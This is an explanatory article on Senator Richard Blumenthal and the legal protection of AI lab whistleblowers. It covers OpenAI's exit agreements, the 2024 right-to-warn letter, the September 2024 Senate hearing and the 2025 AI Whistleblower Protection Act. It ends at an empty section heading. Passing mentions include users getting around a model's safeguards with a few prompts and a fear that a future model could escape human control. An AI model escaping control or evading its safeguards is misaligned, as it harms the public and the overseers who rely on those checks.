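# Richard Blumenthal on AI whistleblowers and the right of lab employees to warn

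## OpenAI's exit agreements and the June 2024 letter on a right to warn

Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, is one of the members of Congress who have taken up the question of whether the law should protect AI company employees who warn of danger. According to his office, he was US Attorney for Connecticut, the state's chief federal prosecutor, from 1977 to 1981, and the state's attorney general from 1991 to 2011. In 2024 he chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law.

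Blumenthal already had experience with technology insiders. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, left the company with internal documents about the harm its products did to teenagers. She gave information to Blumenthal, who then chaired a consumer protection subcommittee, and to Marsha Blackburn, its senior Republican, as his office announced in *Blumenthal & Blackburn to Hold Hearing With Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen* (2021). Blumenthal presided when Haugen testified on October 5, 2021. In the official transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), he thanks her for her "courage and strength in coming forward", likens the documents to the tobacco industry files that surfaced when he sued cigarette makers as attorney general, and calls on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, to investigate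 Facebook. He closed by asking what she would tell other technology workers troubled by what they saw. She answered that more of them should come forward through legitimate channels such as Congress. In written answers after the hearing, Haugen added that a bus driver or a hospital worker would have a number to call about a danger to the public, and that she had known of nothing similar while at Facebook.

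### What the law protected in 2024

A whistleblower law forbids an employer to punish a worker for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. This punishment, called retaliation, can include dismissal, demotion or threats. A worker who faces retaliation can usually sue or complain to a government agency, and ask for money or the job back. But the law covers only a "protected disclosure", and whether a report counts as one depends on its subject, who receives it and what the worker reasonably believed.

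The United States had no single statute of this kind in 2024. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees. LawAI, a legal research group, explains in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that no federal statute protects other workers by default, but Congress has made exceptions industry by industry. Railway workers can report breaches of rail safety law, and workers in food plants have similar protection. Other federal protections cover reports of particular offences. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats* (2024) lists tax evasion, money laundering, foreign bribery and fraud against the public health programmes Medicare and Medicaid. None of these protections concerned AI. Haugen had relied on the SEC's protections, which applied because she alleged that Facebook had misled its investors. Someone worried about a dangerous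 model would have needed a similar legal basis.

State law filled part of the gap. California matters most because most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters there, and its statute is fairly strong. It protects private and public employees, whether they report to a government agency or inside the company, but only if they report a violation of federal, state or local law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says most other states have the same limit and names New York as the exception. In 2025, LawAI also cited Illinois, whose statute by then covered an employee who believed in good faith that the employer's activity posed a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety.

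In an example from LawAI, a company's own tests show that its model gives very effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, once a user gets around its safeguards with a few well-chosen prompts. The company releases the model anyway, then fires an employee who worked on the tests for confidentially telling the government. California's statute does not protect the employee unless the release broke a law or regulation. Courts in many states forbid some dismissals that violate "public policy", and the employee might win on that ground, but even with a lawyer's help it is hard to predict how a court would rule.

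Contracts make employees' position worse. Technology companies routinely have staff sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid them to reveal confidential information. Non-disparagement agreements go further and forbid criticism of the company, even if it uses only public information. American courts generally let adults sign away their rights, and although judges sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, few employees want to be the test case. Employees who disclose trade secrets also risk lawsuits and even criminal charges. Since 2016 a federal statute has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It would not protect the employee in LawAI's example either.

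### The exit agreements

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked departing employees for both kinds of promise. According to Business Insider's summary of reporting by the news site Vox, some had seven days to sign a separation agreement, and the company pushed back against at least two people who wanted more time. The agreement barred them for life from criticising OpenAI. Pixel Envy, in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, quotes the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, who had seen the text, as writing that even acknowledging the NDA violated it.

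The agreement had force because it put money employees had already earned at risk. OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, and a departing employee who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, risked losing all their vested equity (the part they had already earned), which could be worth millions of dollars. Severance pay offered in exchange for silence is different, because an employee can turn it down and be no worse off.

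The secrecy clause helps explain why outsiders heard nothing for years. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by an organisation that helps AI whistleblowers find legal support, dates the practice to 2017, while Business Insider says the language had been standard since 2019. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on a web forum, says hundreds of former employees were under such obligations, and AIWI cites an estimate of more than 500.

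Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. He had spent two years on the company's governance and safety teams, working mainly on forecasting, and announced his resignation in April 2024 on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. His posts that month did not mention the agreement. On May 11 he confirmed his refusal in a comment and said the equity at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later valued the equity at between $1.7 million and $2 million. He wrote that he wanted to "retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", though he was not yet sure what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined OpenAI.

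The comment spread quickly, and on May 17 Vox published Piper's investigation. Piper reported that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so over an unsigned agreement. He added that the clause should never have been in the documents and that he had not known about it.

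On May 22 Vox reported on leaked company documents that cast doubt on that last claim. According to Gizmodo's summary, the signatures of Altman and other senior executives appeared under provisions that put departing employees' equity at risk. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed separation agreements containing the language, and he told colleagues that his team had caught the problem about a month earlier. Altman's signature shows that he approved the documents, but not that he read the clause. Kwon's remark is more awkward for the company because it means part of OpenAI's leadership knew of the problem for weeks before the public apology.

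Altman and Kwon took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on May 22, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). OpenAI changed its policy the next day, telling former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company said it would drop the non-disparagement language from its standard exit papers and release people who had already agreed to it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A provision was mutual if the company had also promised not to disparage the employee.

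OpenAI's reversal was a real gain for Kokotajlo and most others who had left, but it came about through publicity rather than an order from a court or regulator. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, therefore think it settled little, because the law that had let OpenAI propose such terms had not changed and any other AI company could still propose them. Others had used similar terms. In July 2024 a co-founder of Anthropic, a rival AI company, said that it had been removing non-disparagement language from its severance agreements since June 1 and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms people had already signed. OpenAI's reversal also left ordinary confidentiality agreements in place, and these were the obstacle for employees who wanted to give warnings based on inside knowledge.

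### The letter and its four requests

On June 4, 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's reversal, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo organised it with Daniel Ziegler, an engineer who had left OpenAI in 2021. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, had approached Kokotajlo after the Vox story and represented the group without charge.

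Eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Kokotajlo, Ziegler, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Saunders (2024) confirmed his signature in written testimony to the Senate that September. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

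The signatories argue that AI companies hold a great deal of unpublished information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the various risks are. The companies have only weak duties to share any of it with governments and none to share it with the public, and they have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments supervise them effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Yet confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". In their view, whistleblower law does not help much, because it deals with illegal conduct and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

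The signatories' case for protecting employees' speech rests on the period before AI regulation exists. One could object that such protection is a poor substitute for regulation, and the signatories would probably have agreed that regulation is the remedy for its absence. Their case weakens as outside supervision improves, though perhaps not by much. Bullock and Arnold point out that in the heavily regulated securities industry, the SEC has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion for information since 2012.

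The signatories then asked AI companies to commit to four principles.

The letter's first principle responded directly to the exit agreements. Under it, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with "any vested economic benefit".

Next, the company would help set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, with regulators, and with a suitable independent organisation that has expertise in the subject.

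The third principle, on open criticism, would let employees raise concerns about the company's technology with the public, the board, regulators or an independent body, so long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.

The fourth principle went furthest because it covered confidential information. The company would not retaliate against employees who publicly shared confidential information related to risk after other processes had failed. The signatories said that employees should release no more confidential material than necessary, and that once an adequate process exists for reporting anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, employees should use it first. Until then, they "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

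The letter's right to warn would let employees go public immediately if their company has no working channel for raising concerns, but only as a last resort if it has one. That gives companies a reason to build the channel. The signatories did not specify who decides whether a process is adequate, how long an employee must wait before treating it as failed, or how the third principle's promise to protect trade secrets limits the disclosures that the fourth would allow. An employee and an employer could therefore disagree about whether a disclosure was allowed, and under a voluntary commitment no outside judge would necessarily settle the dispute.

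There are serious arguments against protecting any disclosure to the public. LawAI, which favours new whistleblower laws, warns that a rule covering every disclosure about advanced models would let a company acquire a rival's secrets by hiring people who know them. A public account of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or hostile states reproduce it. These objections are much weaker against confidential reports to a government office, so the right to report to officials needs separate treatment from the right to warn the public. The June letter asked for both. But a right to report to officials does little to help if none of them has the duty or expertise to act on the report, and in June 2024 the signatories saw no effective government oversight of AI companies.

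OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest A.I. systems", agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and would keep talking to governments and civil society. She pointed to a 24-hour anonymous hotline for staff and to a safety and security committee that OpenAI had set up in late May. The hotline partly met the letter's second principle, but it was the company's own, and Held's statement did not commit OpenAI to the fourth. Ziegler told CNN that it was "really hard to tell from the outside" how seriously OpenAI took its safety commitments. Google did not answer reporters' requests for comment.

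By November 2024 OpenAI had published a policy on raising concerns, including those about AI safety. A spokesperson told Bloomberg Tax that the policy protected employees who took an issue to any government agency. The company still barred employees from revealing trade secrets. AIWI, which reviewed the policy, cautioned that its protections against retaliation might be voluntary promises that employees could not legally enforce.

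### The SEC complaint and the letters from Congress

The June letter asked for voluntary promises, but OpenAI whistleblowers also relied on existing law that summer in a complaint to the SEC. On July 1, a letter went to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" people, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The Washington Post broke the story on July 13. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements violated an SEC rule that forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report securities violations to the agency. They said the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that employees had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, keep the agreements secret even where they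 were evidence of a violation, and waive the financial awards Congress had created to encourage reporting.

The complaint was narrower than the June letter. It concerned access to regulators, and the rule behind it protects reports of possible securities law violations. Even if the SEC had upheld every allegation, an employee with evidence of a lawful but dangerous model would still have had no protection for taking that evidence to the press. The whistleblowers still wanted enforcement, arguing that OpenAI's changes in May did not make up for past violations and that other companies needed to see a penalty. OpenAI said publicly that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Neither the SEC nor OpenAI has disclosed any action that followed.

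Members of Congress wrote to Altman three times in the next few weeks. Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King signed the first letter, dated July 22, which Schatz's office (2024) published. Most of its twelve questions concern safety testing and security. The senators also asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to remove any other term that could punish public criticism, such as a power to exclude former staff from private sales of their shares. They noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers and asked whether it met the same standard. Stephen Kohn, the lawyer for the SEC whistleblowers, called these requests "not sufficient" to undo the effect on employees, according to *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* by Luskin (2024), who worked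 for Kohn's law firm.

Kwon answered the five senators on July 31. He wrote that OpenAI had told staff in its handbook that they could report to any government agency, and that it had voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees. The second claim was broader than the company's claim in May, which made an exception for mutual agreements.

Chuck Grassley (2024), an Iowa Republican with a long record on whistleblower law, wrote to OpenAI on his own on August 1. He asked for copies of the revised agreements. He also asked how often employees had sought OpenAI's permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and what the outcome of each request was. This question concerned a central issue in the SEC complaint, because a company that requires permission can refuse it and can also find out who is about to report the company.

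On August 8, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, followed up on Kwon's answers in a letter that Senator Warren's office (2024) published. They asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether anyone had suffered for using it. They also asked which document would prevail if the handbook, which promised that staff could go to the government, conflicted with an agreement an employee had signed.

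Blumenthal signed none of the three letters, and he appears to have made no public statement about the June right-to-warn letter. His involvement began on September 17, 2024, when his subcommittee took testimony from former insiders. One of them, Saunders, attached the full text of the June letter to his written statement.

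## The September 2024 Senate hearing with AI company insiders

Blumenthal's subcommittee held its hearing, "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives", on September 17, 2024. It was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, an announcement from his office. Altman and other executives had testified at earlier ones. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican and the subcommittee's senior minority member, said that executives "always seem to have a very significant financial interest" in what they say, according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), published by the news site Tech Policy Press.

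This time all four witnesses had inside experience of AI companies. William Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI researching how to understand and control AI systems before resigning in February 2024. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, had been on OpenAI's governing nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023, when the board tried and failed to remove Altman. Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist, had founded an ethical AI team at Google and now worked at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023, and had since helped draft California bills on faked election videos.

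### What Saunders said about OpenAI

In his most concrete disclosure, Saunders said that for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other employees ("engineers" in his written testimony) bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. Anyone who copies a model's files can run it outside the company's monitoring. Saunders named foreign adversaries among the likely thieves. He did not allege that anyone had stolen a model, and he gave no dates for the weaknesses.

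Saunders also said that OpenAI had repeatedly put speed of deployment ahead of rigorous testing, though he credited the company with pioneering some of the tests. Later in the hearing he explained that the company tells customers a product will ship by a certain date, and the safety work then has to fit into the time left. Days before the hearing, OpenAI had announced o1, a model that could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Saunders saw a real risk that the company would miss dangerous abilities in later models. He had left OpenAI seven months before, so his remarks on o1 were presumably based on what the company had published.

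Saunders's third disclosure was about the Superalignment team, where he had worked on ways to control AI systems that might outsmart the people supervising them. By September 2024 the team no longer existed. Saunders said its leaders and many of its main researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". Blumenthal read out a public statement by one of those leaders, Jan Leike, who had been Saunders's manager for much of his time at OpenAI. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leadership about its priorities until they reached a breaking point.

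Saunders testified under oath and largely from direct experience, but he brought no internal documents, and OpenAI had no witness at the hearing. He could describe the company's internal security and testing only up to February 2024, so his testimony doesn't show how well OpenAI guards its models today.

Toner gave some support to his account of testing. In the *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she writes that launch dates at some companies dictate how much safety work gets done, and that her time on OpenAI's board taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, she gave two examples that the press had already reported. In the first, Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board it had set up with OpenAI to coordinate such launches. In the second, people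 inside OpenAI had complained that the company could not fully carry out its safety commitments before it launched GPT-4o, with a new voice assistant, the day before a Google event.

Toner had left the board before the GPT-4o launch, so she did not witness it directly. Blumenthal acknowledged that there were limits on what she could discuss publicly and did not press her. Although she was testifying at the Senate's invitation, she told Hawley she would answer as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed.

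### The exchange on whistleblowers

Toner, Saunders and Mitchell each mentioned whistleblowers in their opening statements. Late in the hearing, in his second round of questions, Blumenthal noted that several witnesses had spoken of the need to protect whistleblowers and invited anyone who wished to say more.

Saunders went first. He described the exit agreement OpenAI had put to him when he resigned, and said it had made him aware of the legal position of employees who want to talk about problems. He said such employees need to know whom to talk to, because it is unclear which parts of the government have expertise in which issues. The person they reach has to understand the problem and have some ability to act on it. He said employees also need legal protection that applies to a "suspected harm or risk imposed on society" as well as to a suspected violation of law.

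Mitchell described the same situation from the position of an employee still deciding what to do. She had tried to work out when reporting a concern would count as whistleblowing and when it would break her NDA, but had found no one to ask. In her account, it is "you and you alone" against a rich company whose lawyers are ready to seize on the smallest mistake, and an employee who loses their job may also lose the money to pay a lawyer. Mitchell wanted an agency that people could call with hypothetical questions, which Haugen had also lacked at Facebook. She also suggested that companies could explain whistleblowing to new staff at orientation. In *Written Testimony*, Mitchell (2024) compares the arrangement she wants to the SEC's role in finance and says that workers should be able to report bad development practices or false public statements to a government-supported body.

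Toner then said that because there is so little regulation of technology, many of the worrying practices are not illegal, and it is very unclear whether existing whistleblower protections apply to them. A potential whistleblower would have to guess: "is this enough of a financial issue that the SEC would cover me?" She concluded that the need for protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules".

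All three asked for a safe way to reach the government, but none specifically asked the senators to write the June letter's right to warn the public into law.

Blumenthal called Toner's point really important and restated it. He said a company's failure to develop safety and control features in a product is "not illegal perhaps", so a "strict reading of whistleblower laws" may not cover it, even if the practice is unethical and harmful.

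### Unsafe but legal

The argument rests on the fact that whistleblower statutes usually protect only reports of lawbreaking. In 2024, no federal statute set standards for how AI companies should test their models, secure them or decide when to withhold them. A company could therefore often do these things badly without breaking the law, and an employee who reported it might not be protected. Because such conduct could still endanger many people, the law fails to protect some of the employees whose warnings would be most useful.

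Saying that such employees have no protection would be too strong, and both Toner and Blumenthal hedged the claim. State law might still cover some of them. But an employee has to decide whether to speak before any court has ruled, and uncertainty may be enough to keep someone quiet. Toner's example of a worker guessing at the SEC's jurisdiction requires only that the law be unclear.

It also matters whether the conduct Saunders disclosed was really legal, and some of it may not have been. OpenAI was raising billions of dollars and saying publicly that it took security seriously. If it had misled investors about weaknesses that exposed its most valuable models to theft, an employee might have had something to take to the SEC, as Haugen did. It is much harder to find a violation in the company cutting a test short to meet a launch date, or giving a research team too few resources. Hawley read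 Toner a passage of Altman's earlier testimony about OpenAI's extensive testing and outside reviews, and asked whether it was accurate. She replied that one could accurately describe the company's activities that way, and that the question was "how much is enough". A law against false statements does little to help an employee who thinks the company describes its testing accurately but does too little of it.

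The argument is weakest in assuming that someone can tell when a lawful practice is harmful. In her written testimony, Toner described the science of measuring AI risks as extremely immature, with no agreed methods and wide disagreement among experts. An employee who calls a test inadequate may be in a technical dispute where the company is right. That is a good reason to protect safety complaints only when the danger is serious and the employee's belief is reasonable. It is a weaker reason to refuse protection for confidential reports to an official, since a mistaken report takes some time to investigate but reveals nothing to the public.

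Congress could close the gap by writing safety rules that make the conduct a violation, or by extending whistleblower protection to employees who report dangers when no rule has been broken.

Safety rules would set requirements for companies, and the agency enforcing them could act on an employee's report. They would also protect some whistleblowers even if Congress said nothing about whistleblowing. California's statute covers reports of federal violations, so a federal testing requirement would protect someone in San Francisco who reported a skipped test. Saunders thought such rules could be limited to models that tests showed had reached a dangerous level of ability, which would exempt most systems. But rules take time to write, and with the science this unsettled, lawmakers are bound to miss dangers, some of which employees are likely to notice first.

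A whistleblower law that covered risk would reach such cases sooner and give officials information they need to write sensible rules. On its own, though, it might deliver a well-founded warning to an official with no power to act on it, and Saunders had asked for someone who could. The two reforms make up for each other's weaknesses. Toner recommended both in her written testimony, asking for legal channels for safety concerns that existing whistleblower law does not cover, along with disclosure requirements and independent audits. If Congress could pass only one reform at first, the case for starting with whistleblower protection is that lawmakers would not have to settle in advance what counts as safe.

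Under either reform, retaliation would still be hard to prove. Most American employment is at will, so an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason. Mitchell says in her written testimony that a company can therefore easily punish a whistleblower and claim another motive. As far as she can understand, this makes current protections "virtually meaningless". She is not a lawyer, and employees do sometimes win retaliation cases. Still, her objection implies that a new law's value would depend heavily on who has to prove the reason for a dismissal and whether the employee can afford to contest it.

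Harris did not join the exchange on whistleblowers, but his testimony bears on the remaining alternative, relying on companies' promises, as the June letter had done. He called voluntary self-regulation a myth. In 2018, he said, Facebook chose to show people fewer viral videos, TikTok took that business, and Facebook and Instagram were now trying to win it back with the same sort of videos. A company that promised not to punish whistleblowers would not lose customers to a rival in quite this way, but it could withdraw the promise if keeping it began to hurt its business.

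### Pay and promotion

After discussing the legal gap, Blumenthal asked whether promotions, bonuses and other rewards at these companies favoured employees who made products safer or those who got them to market fastest.

Harris answered with a story from his early days at Facebook. An acquaintance told him that the civic integrity team's work sounded interesting but that he would never join such a team, because the most its members could show in a performance review was that they had stopped something from happening. Harris heard versions of this throughout his time in the industry, including from people whose employers had asked them to prove that their work had reduced public relations emergencies. Mitchell agreed that "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist". She added that people who work on safety and ethics rise more slowly than their peers, and so are less likely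 to reach positions where they could change how a company behaves.

Saunders spoke more about OpenAI's goals than its pay. One goal, "maintaining research velocity", made the company reluctant to adopt security measures that would slow researchers down.

The witnesses' answers offer a plausible explanation of why a safety concern might stall inside a company even if nobody tries to suppress it. Managers whose own advancement depends on launches have little reason to pass it upwards. An internal hotline would not change those incentives, which strengthens the case for letting employees take a concern outside the company. But the answers do not establish how any AI lab rewarded its staff in 2024, because none of the witnesses gave figures on pay or promotion, and Harris and Mitchell were describing large technology companies they had already left.

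### How far Blumenthal went

Blumenthal accepted Toner's account of the problem but did not commit to a remedy. He did not say that Congress should protect employees who report lawful but dangerous conduct, and he proposed no wording for such a protection. The question about incentives followed immediately, and he did not return to whistleblowers in his closing remarks.

Blumenthal and Hawley had drafted a framework for an AI law. In his opening statement, Blumenthal listed its principles: licences and transparency requirements for companies developing high-risk AI, an independent and expert oversight body, watermarks and other disclosure when AI is in use, and enforcement that would make companies liable for harm. He said that, as a former prosecutor, he considered enforcement "absolutely key". He did not mention whistleblower protection, and the witnesses who praised the framework did not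 say it included any. Saunders welcomed its oversight body and transparency requirements but asked separately for whistleblower protection. Harris singled out licensing, liability and ways of tracing AI-generated content.

The framework could still have helped whistleblowers indirectly. If licences carried safety conditions, employees could report breaches of them, and an expert oversight body could be the contact point Saunders wanted. But the framework would need a further provision to bar companies from dismissing employees who made reports, at least in states whose laws did not already do so.

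The framework was not yet a bill. Blumenthal told supporters he would not hold them to backing legislation they had not read, and that he hoped to have the text "very, very shortly". He had invited the witnesses to suggest ways to strengthen the framework, and three of the four asked for whistleblower protection that afternoon. He did not say whether he would add such protection. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024), the official page for the hearing, has the witnesses' written statements but lists no follow-up questions from him.

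## Federal bills to protect AI whistleblowers and Blumenthal's part in them

On May 15, 2025, eight months after the hearing, Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which would protect AI workers who report a danger even when nobody has broken a law. The bill lists five co-sponsors: Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. In the joint announcement, Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), Coons said technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators and independent researchers do. Two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, took up a matching bill in the House.

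### What workers could report, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of any business that pays them for their work, not just AI companies. Its definition of artificial intelligence includes software that a hospital uses to read scans, but excludes common products with AI inside, such as word processors. The bill would probably not cover a board member like Toner, because directors are not usually employees.

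Workers could report an "AI security vulnerability", meaning any lapse in security that could let someone acquire emerging AI technology "by theft or other means". The technology would have to be at or above the state of the art at the time of the lapse. A lapse would qualify even if nobody had stolen anything and it broke no law.

They could also report an "AI violation", which includes any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It also includes a failure to "appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. This second provision addresses the problem Toner raised of conduct that is harmful but lawful.

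The danger test comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which has applied it to federal employees for decades. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not read it to require a catastrophe. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling the Washington Post that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. In her case, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how serious it would be. An engineer who has watched a model give working instructions for a nerve agent could answer all of those questions. Someone who fears that a future model will escape human control may have good reasons, but would struggle to say how likely that is or when it might happen, and a court could find the danger too speculative.

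The bill protects a report of conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" to be a vulnerability or violation, even if the worker is mistaken.

The report can go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, it can go to a supervisor or to anyone the worker reasonably believes has authority to investigate or stop the misconduct. The bill also protects workers who testify or help in an official investigation. The June 2024 letter also sought a right to warn the public, but Grassley's bill does not include journalists, outside researchers or the public among the permitted recipients.

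### How workers would enforce their rights

An employer could not fire, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass a worker for a protected report, or discriminate in the terms of employment "or post-employment". The post-employment protection matters at companies like OpenAI, where former staff may still hold equity.

A worker who suffers retaliation complains first to the Secretary of Labor. If the department has made no final decision after 180 days, and the worker has not delayed the case in bad faith, the worker can sue in federal district court and have a jury trial. The worker has six years from the retaliation to sue, or three years from learning the relevant facts, with an outer limit of ten years. In practice workers may have less time, because the bill takes its complaint procedure from a law for airline workers that allows only 90 days to file with the department, and it does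 not clearly replace that deadline.

The airline law also supplies the rules of proof, which partly answer Mitchell's objection that a company can punish a whistleblower and claim another motive. According to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the worker need only show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

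A worker who wins gets their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensatory damages, including case costs and reasonable lawyers' fees. No contract can waive these rights, and an employer cannot require private arbitration first.

The ban on waivers would have weakened OpenAI's exit agreement without voiding it. OpenAI could not have used the agreement to punish a former employee for taking a safety concern to a Senate committee. But the bill would not have stopped the company from asking departing staff not to criticise it in the press, and Kokotajlo would still have had to choose between refusing to make that promise and keeping his equity.

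### Saunders's disclosures under the bill

Saunders's account of OpenAI's security matches the bill's definition of an AI security vulnerability almost word for word. The weaknesses he described exposed GPT-4, which was among the best models in the world when he worked there, and it would not matter that he alleged no theft. The bill would have protected him as a former employee speaking to a committee of Congress, even though the hearing was public. It would not have covered the same disclosure to a newspaper.

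It is much less clear that the bill would protect his complaints about rushed testing. No federal rule specified how OpenAI had to test its models, so Saunders would probably have had to rely on the danger test, and a general complaint that a company puts speed ahead of rigour does not identify a specific danger. His remarks about o1 come closer to meeting that test, since they concerned a biological risk that OpenAI had announced. The company could reply that testing the model and publishing the result was an appropriate response. Saunders might still win by showing that he reasonably believed otherwise, but a lawyer could not have promised him beforehand that he would.

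The employee in LawAI's biological weapon example would be in a stronger position, because the danger is specific and the company released the model anyway.

Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, proposes that the bill also protect reports that a company has broken its own safety procedures, citing OpenAI's hurried testing of GPT-4o as an example. This would make reporting easier, because employees can often tell that the company skipped a promised test without having to determine how dangerous the model is. But companies could reduce their legal exposure by promising less.

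### Gaps and objections

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want to amend it. They object mainly to the phrase about failing to respond appropriately, which the bill does not define and which has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that a worker would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the employer handled it badly, while the employer could cite any response, even a cosmetic one, as a defence. This overstates the burden, because the worker needs only a reasonable belief on each point. But companies nearly always do something about a danger they know of, and courts could spend years deciding how much is enough. Deleting the phrase would leave the familiar test from the Whistleblower Protection Act, with no obvious loss to the public.

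The bill also leaves out many people who test models for outside organisations. Labs often give these evaluators access through unpaid partnerships, so they are not employees or contractors of the lab. Yet they may be the first to see that a company has reported its test results selectively. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement with the company.

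Another problem is that twice their salary might replace only a fraction of what senior staff, who often know the most, would lose. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. They think the bill would probably let a worker recover vested equity, but the case law on unvested equity is unsettled.

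An employee who wrongly thinks an NDA forbids reporting may keep quiet, and the bar on waivers doesn't prevent this. Gitau and colleagues therefore want a ban on agreements that discourage reporting, modelled on the SEC rule that OpenAI's whistleblowers invoked in July 2024. They also want protection for foreign workers whose visas depend on their employer, since a worker who has to leave the country gets little from winning a case years later.

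Their most ambitious proposal would protect disclosures to the public if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. It would not cover classified information. They call this unprecedented in the United States, which is too strong, because the Whistleblower Protection Act can protect federal employees who go to the press, as Chambers did. Grassley's bill takes the danger test from that law but protects disclosures to far fewer recipients. The risk to trade secrets is a reason for the difference, but it does not justify refusing to protect public disclosures in every emergency.

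Industry's view of the bill is hard to establish. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a bill-tracking page, lists only one organisation lobbying on it, the software industry association BSA, with eight filings, and does not give BSA's position. An employer could fairly object that the bill covers almost every business that uses AI, and that reports to the government may contain valuable secrets. The bill's breadth is less of a concern because workers outside the leading AI companies would be protected only if they reported a breach of federal law or a serious danger. The risk to secrets is a stronger objection, since a member of Congress who receives a report could make it public.

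California has already passed a narrower protection in its AI safety law, SB 53. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it protects safety disclosures only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A warning that a model might help someone kill twenty people would fall short of that threshold but could meet the federal bill's test. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies. The final law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovered a danger might not be protected.

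### The defence bill and the wider AI bills

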